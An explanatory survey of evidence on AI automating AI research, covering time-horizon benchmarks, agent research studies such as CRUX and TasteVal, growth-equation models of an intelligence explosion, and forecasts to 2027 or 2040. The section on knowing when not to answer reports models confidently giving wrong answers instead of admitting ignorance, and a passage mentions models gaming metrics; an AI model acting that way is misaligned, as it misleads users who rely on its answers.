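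Ho and colleagues point out that their extrapolation ignores whatever drives the trend, so it can't predict a slowdown caused by one of those drivers weakening. If developers have kept the trend line straight by spending more each year, it could flatten when they can't raise the money. A straight line also isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion, because METR's line would bend upwards if AI were speeding up its own improvement enough to shorten each doubling.

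Naam's main objection is that horizons on test tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models perform in in-house research. At 80% reliability, Naam's horizon estimates for the same models, based on their index scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Naam discusses the response that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible. If 15% of all tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon of the model in the earlier example would fall from 26 minutes to about 5. If 19% were impossible, it would fall more than thirtyfold, to less than a minute, with no change in what the model can do.

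But impossible requests probably aren't the whole explanation, because METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

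## Tests that compare checkable tasks with open-ended ones

METR keeps its tasks tidy so that a program can score them, and tasks that a program can score are also good for training. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 2 attempts out of 10. A program can test all ten answers in seconds, and the next round of training will favour whatever the two good answers did differently. Developers can repeat this for a huge number of problems without paying people to read the answers.

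A task is checkable if a computer can judge the result quickly. Choosing a research direction is open-ended, because it has no quick or agreed test of success. A developer could wait to see how each choice turns out, but that might take months and yield a single score. Asking experts is faster, but they disagree. If each expert picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it takes about 65 experts for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

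This predicts uneven skills, with AI strongest where feedback is reliable and easy to get. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, give the same explanation for why models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the answer by experiment or proof. The rival prediction is that skill carries over, because a model that practises on code and mathematics may learn to break up a problem, notice its own mistakes and abandon a bad approach, all of which would also help with open-ended work.

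Both predictions are consistent with a gap today, but they differ on how it changes as models get better at checkable tasks. The factor studies provide little evidence on this, because most of the benchmarks they use are easy to score. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, points out that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate how well models do in real work.

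### METR's tests of judgment

METR's evaluations of new Anthropic models have repeatedly found a gap between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

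In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its results in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. (Anthropic had the chance to edit this summary before METR approved the final text.)

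METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with both the speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of judgment. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA from 560 short texts that take positions on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Nobody can look up whether the positions are true, but experts can judge how good the arguments against them are. The model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' (Epoch AI).

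One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a low score could partly reflect disagreement with one person's taste. But when two or more people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two judgment tasks. In one, models rated philosophical arguments, probably those in LMCA, and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored.

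Models had improved at designing tests but weren't yet good at it, though press accounts of the design task are confusing. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that recent models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both could be true, since a design might barely meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running, but Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar was.

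### Research papers by AI agents

The most detailed test of open-ended research comes from CRUX, a project that sets AI agents long tasks in realistic conditions. In its first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention. The task was long and messy, but it had a clear finish, which was the app's publication in the store.

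For the next test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions with no clear end point. They took the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model has handled before, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, web access and specialised processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

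The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were similar to the human researchers' first ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when the results were disappointing, they abandoned them and wrote papers about the failure. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

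The agents also managed the project poorly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model-use budget. The agents set up AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors what they expected. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who described likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents didn't. The gap between the agents' engineering and their judgment was therefore wider than these specialists had predicted.

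Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, had also argued publicly that AI's effects would be gradual. These biases probably don't explain the result, because even the agents' own reviewers rejected the papers, and repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. A more serious limitation is that the study had no comparison group of human researchers working for the same six days. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a high professional standard, but not how far they were behind a person with the same deadline.

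Scores from AI reviewers showed a similar pattern in another experiment, where agents chose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two reviewing models gave five papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

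### TasteVal, and why it doesn't contradict CRUX

A test published two months after the CRUX study seems to show the opposite. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This is a demanding comparison because the best attempt on a task is usually much better than a typical expert's.

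| | CRUX | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Central questions of two unpublished papers | Eight research tasks |
| What the model does | The whole project, including the finished paper | Designs experiments and interprets them |
| Who runs the experiments | The model's own agents | A fixed coding agent |
| Measure of success | The original authors' reviews | Efficient use of experimental computing power |
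| Compared with | The standard of a leading conference | The best of the experts' attempts |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The newer model might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. TasteVal's measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best AI models would have matched the best human attempts around June 2026, about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents at about that time, and the agents still failed.

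The tests also require different kinds of judgment. TasteVal compares how efficiently attempts use computing power, which requires some way of telling how much each achieved, so it measures how well a model chooses the next experiment when the goal is already set. In CRUX, the agent also had to decide what would count as an answer, whether its data were good enough and when to start again. A model could be excellent at choosing experiments for a given goal and still be bad at deciding what the goal should be.

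The same habit can help an agent in one test and hurt it in the other. An agent that runs a few small experiments and then stops will look efficient if its conclusion is right. The CRUX agents did something similar, but their reviewers gave them no credit for saving money.

TASTE, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests only the choice of which research to pursue. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, producing 92 verdicts that other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of the time, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, but it scored only 60% at its highest reasoning effort, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 92 pairs. Models may therefore be much better at designing experiments for a given question than at recognising which question is worth asking, though this benchmark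 covers just one field and predates the newest models.

### Knowing when not to answer

Models are also uneven at recognising what they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

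Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 59% of those 40, it is wrong about 24 times and declines to answer the other 16. If the second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, it is wrong once or twice and declines to answer about 38. Both get 60 right, but a user would have to check the first model's work far more carefully.

Carbon and Astra both ranked at or near the top of the firm's overall index, so a high general score says little about how often a model guesses. This is a clear exception to the pattern of scores that rise and fall together. It may not be a difference in ability, though. Developers can encourage or discourage guessing by how they reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing pays only when the model is more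 than 50% likely to be right. (Artificial Analysis also tested the models at different effort settings, which makes the exact figures harder to compare.)

### Patel's argument from mathematics

The unevenness of AI's skills may not matter if they are good enough for AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that they soon will be. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

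Patel accepts that AI has made most progress on the checkable parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. But Patel draws a different lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Patel thinks AI research depends less on inventing new concepts than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why they work, and they can measure whether a new method succeeds. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas may be enough to find one. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers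 published it in 2017, but according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, they could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. Patel concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and human experts in every field by 2030.

The comparison is strongest for work that is already checkable, such as making a training program run faster, and weaker for other work in an AI laboratory. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, but a promising change to a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can be slow and expensive. A single number can also be the wrong target. METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success, and more persistence would only have taken it further in the wrong direction. The transformer example also relies on hindsight. The ingredients were available in 2015, but so were many others,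 and somebody had to choose which ones to combine. AI systems might make up for poor selection by trying many more combinations, if they have enough computing power to test them.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a known metric. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind and how much is open-ended. If most of it is improving known metrics, AI could greatly speed up its own development while remaining bad at choosing research questions, and failures like those in CRUX would matter less than they seem.

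Patel's forecast for every other field needs more than that, as Chalmers's version of the argument did. Skill at AI research would have to carry over to work that has no reliable score, or AI researchers would have to find ways to train models without quick feedback. Patel doesn't think current models can do all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

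### How fast open-ended skills are improving

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on CRUX, which has produced only one set of results for open-ended research. To show that the gap has grown, researchers would need to test both kinds of work repeatedly, on comparable scales.

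Cooper and colleagues have the longest series of measurements. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of three tests: LMCA (60%), a test of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent (20%) and multiple-choice questions in decision theory (20%). Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 points. Because human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge of arguments would get only about 85 points on LMCA, so the practical maximum for the index is

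0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

This steady improvement supports the prediction that skill carries over, although developers may also have trained their models on similar material. The results on the three parts of the index are more complicated. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right on the decision theory questions, which have definite answers. Models remain well below the maximum on LMCA, as one would expect for a task that requires judgment, but also on the consistency test, which a computer can easily mark. For example, a model shouldn't think it more probable that two things are both true than that the first is true. So models can be weak at a checkable task, perhaps because nobody has trained them on it much.

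Other measurements cover shorter periods. TasteVal's efficiency measure doubles every three months, and METR's results for designing tests went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. We can't compare these rates with the straight line on Cooper and colleagues' index, because each measure uses a different unit. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

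Progress may be slower on the work that AI companies give their own models. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's models in September could complete tasks for the company's researchers with 80% reliability only up to a length of about 12 minutes. That length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. Some of these tasks aren't open-ended and some may have been impossible, so the results reflect the messiness of real work as much as the need for judgment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study of open-ended research with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

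## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

If AI systems could do all of AI research, even if they were still weak at other tasks, each improvement would give the developer more or better automated researchers, but it would also use up one of the easier discoveries. Economists weigh these two effects using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

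### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI methods. If developers can reach last year's level of capability with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes A grow 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast.
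- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A makes further growth 1.41 times slower for the same effort.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it, R also depends on A, because a method that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets the company run twice as many on the same chips. If R is proportional to A, the equation becomes

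growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is called the returns to research, and many papers write it as r.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.933, so the second doubling takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. The total time converges:

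6 + 5.6 + 5.2 + ... = 6/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months.

Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into seven and a half years. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the exponents must change before then. With λ = 0.4 instead, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

| Total growth in A | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
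| λ = 0.6 (speeding up) | 4.2 times | 170 times | 65,000 times |
| λ = 0.5 (steady) | 4 times | 64 times | 1,000 times |
| λ = 0.4 (slowing down) | 3.8 times | 36 times | 220 times |

The cases differ greatly after five years, but they would be hard to tell apart after one year because measurements of A are rough.

Even when the ratio r is above 1, the explosion can be slow. The ratio determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference λ − β determines how abruptly. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and all the doublings fit into about 20 months. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but the doublings take 90 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a "reproduction number", as in an epidemic, and adds the delay between making a discovery and using it in research. An epidemic with a reproduction number just above 1 can take a long time to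 become large.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe what happens after AI takes over AI research, but past progress contains some information about r. If A grew steadily while research effort also grew steadily, then the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A), so

r = growth of A / growth of R.

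The best-known evidence on β comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, they found that ideas are getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in these industries has taken ever more research effort.

Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, although sceptics sometimes treat it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a company with human researchers would have to double its research effort about every seven months to keep A doubling every six months. Ideas would be getting harder to find, but growth would still speed up once AI did the research.

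*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimates r for AI itself, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), reports that their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the ranges around these estimates include values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider their measures of both research effort and its results very imperfect. They concluded that an explosion was hard to rule out and that experiments would help more than further analysis of old data.

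The research organisation Forethought has used similar models to forecast how large an explosion would be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that an explosion in AI software compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years. One reader complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it is. That concern seems fair, because putting guesses into equations doesn't make them more accurate.

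Cunningham and colleagues' newer estimate of r is lower, at about 1, because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The result is very sensitive to these rates. The studies they list include one estimate that efficiency grows 10-fold a year and another that it grows 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training the largest models. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 2.1 under the first estimate and 0.8 under the second.

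Effort may also be growing much faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If A didn't start growing faster to match, r would be lower than the older figures imply.

All these estimates also rely on what happened when companies added human researchers and chips. AI systems doing research could have quite different strengths from human researchers, and a million copies of one system might share the same blind spots.

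### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In the basic equation, doubling A doubles research effort. In practice it doesn't yet, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much each improvement in AI models would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips.

Improvement is measured here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling A adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress speeds up when a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research productivity, which requires an increase of at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for progress to speed up, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

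The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped software engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose 9% per point. Doubling A would then make research only about 1.5 times as productive, and progress would slow without more people or chips.

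Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But the 9% gain per point is a historical average, and the gain has been rising. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 1.9, the highest central estimate for the three fields, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and even the historical average would be enough. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on both a survey and a disputed value of r.

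### One number for many abilities

The model makes the single-quantity assumption through A. When A rises, AI gets better at every part of research and at everything else. Patel defends this assumption in his reply to critics of his forecast. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then worked in many other areas. Patel therefore expects AI that is good at AI research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, with gains in every area.

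Cindy Wu objected that defining a good metric is most of the work, because developers have to turn vague goals into something a model can improve without cheating. Patel replied that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and AI-generated text, both of which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. Cunningham and colleagues, however, suspect that developers can gain from better filtering only once.

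Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case where A has separate effects on "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, and "broad" capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability feeds back into A, so AI's ability to improve algorithms could grow at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than all capabilities accelerating, though a narrow system might discover a better way to learn that also raises broad capability.

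Even within AI research, bottlenecks might make progress come in spurts. If AI makes one of two equally expensive training processes 100 times cheaper, overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on that process can add almost nothing. Someone who measured A during this spurt might think that an explosion had begun.

In Tadepalli's two-quantity model, a separate exponent sets how quickly better technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If that share is 20% and the exponent is 1, doubling the level of technology cuts the share to 10%. If the exponent is 0.1, the share falls only to about 18.7%, and people remain a bottleneck for much longer. Both cases could look the same in a model that includes only how much research AI does.

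### Thinking and computing power

Research effort, R, is also a single number in the basic equation, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula that has an adjustable substitution parameter, ρ (rho). If thinking (L) and computing power for experiments (K) have equal weights, then

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes

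R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

If both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays fixed, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2. This is Amdahl's formula again, with half the work sped up.

In the growth equation, the ceiling stops the loop from sustaining itself. With λ = 0.6, doubling R makes A grow at most 1.52 times as fast. Once growth has received that full boost, nothing further offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and with β = 0.5 each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

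But a ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for decades of progress at the old pace:

| Substitution parameter (ρ) | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | About 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

AI research needs both thinking and computing power, but forecasters also need to know how far extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

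Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If substitution is easy, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If it is 1 or more, a fixed supply of computing power puts no ceiling on research output.

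The first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would let extra thinking replace a great deal of computing power. The second gave −0.10. It allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models, and so get more expensive as models grow. The theory doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

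The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

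The first result is also fragile, because calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity just below 1 means that output has a ceiling in theory, but with equal weights on the inputs that ceiling would be about 300 times the original output.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. The paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

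Training could also hit a limit because some algorithmic improvements help only when developers train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and A, the level of algorithmic progress. With 100 units of computing power, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more computing power.

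In practice, computing power grows. The world's supply of AI chips increases by a factor of about 3.3 each year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in a larger model but expect it to be slower, because chips and power stations take time to build. The loop would make an explosion more likely, but the explosion's speed would depend on the pace of construction.

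### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones applies similar mathematics to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links limit its strength. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In his model, faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links.

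For example, suppose that production consists of 20 equally important tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of 18 of them. With ρ = −1, output rises to 10 times its original level. With ρ = −4, which makes it much harder for one task to compensate for another, output rises to only 1.8 times its original level, or 2.1 times if machines also take over a nineteenth task.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

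Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from their paper in which output is just 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The same post forecasts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider.

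Weak links matter less for the self-improvement loop, because most AI research happens on computers. If r is above 1 and computing power isn't a severe bottleneck, AI could improve explosively for some time before similarly rapid growth appeared in economic statistics.

### 2027 or 2040

Two recent forecasts show how much depends on these assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. An "automated coder" is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating" AI beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

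The group's model places the automated coder on a single scale called effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. It is difficult to know where on the scale the automated coder belongs. The group used to rely on METR's time horizons to place it, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

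Forecasts of when AI will automate coding have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another copy of the update shows Eli Lifland's median moving from early 2032 to mid-2030.

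The biggest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, from which they infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They compared several ways of turning recent evidence into a date:

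| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that developers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

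The similar dates are weaker support than five independent forecasts would be, because much of the evidence comes from one company and some of it from its employees' impressions. The last method also keeps only the model runs that match such a speedup by November, but in August even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave that less than a 4% chance. Keeping only those runs is sensible if the model is sound and only its parameter values were wrong. But a surprise this large could also mean that the model's structure is wrong or that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

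Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity", a loop in which AI keeps finding much better ways to use fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. The gains would have to continue through many factors of ten before stopping, and might then produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

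Kokotajlo's forecast requires r in the growth equation to stay above 1 for many doublings, and thinking to substitute well for computing power. Kokotajlo also expects faster research to remove models' current weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in the loop. If the loop dies out, progress depends more on building chips and collecting data, which take longer.

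The gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement because the dates refer to different events. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive years before AI automates everything else. Patel compares Erdil and Kokotajlo on a single question, whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

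Erdil also now expects faster progress than before. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil argued that fully automating remote work would take about another 30 years. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists Erdil's reasons at the time, including AI's slow progress in independent action, common sense and routine physical tasks. Erdil now expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

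## Measurements of AI research inside a leading company

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November 2026 relied heavily on an estimate based on a single company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate covers a period when AI did a good deal of the research, whereas most earlier estimates of the returns to research came from years when people did nearly all of it.

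### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

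METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers can see what kinds of evidence were removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR cautions that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

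Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have simply confirmed its own expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial speedup.

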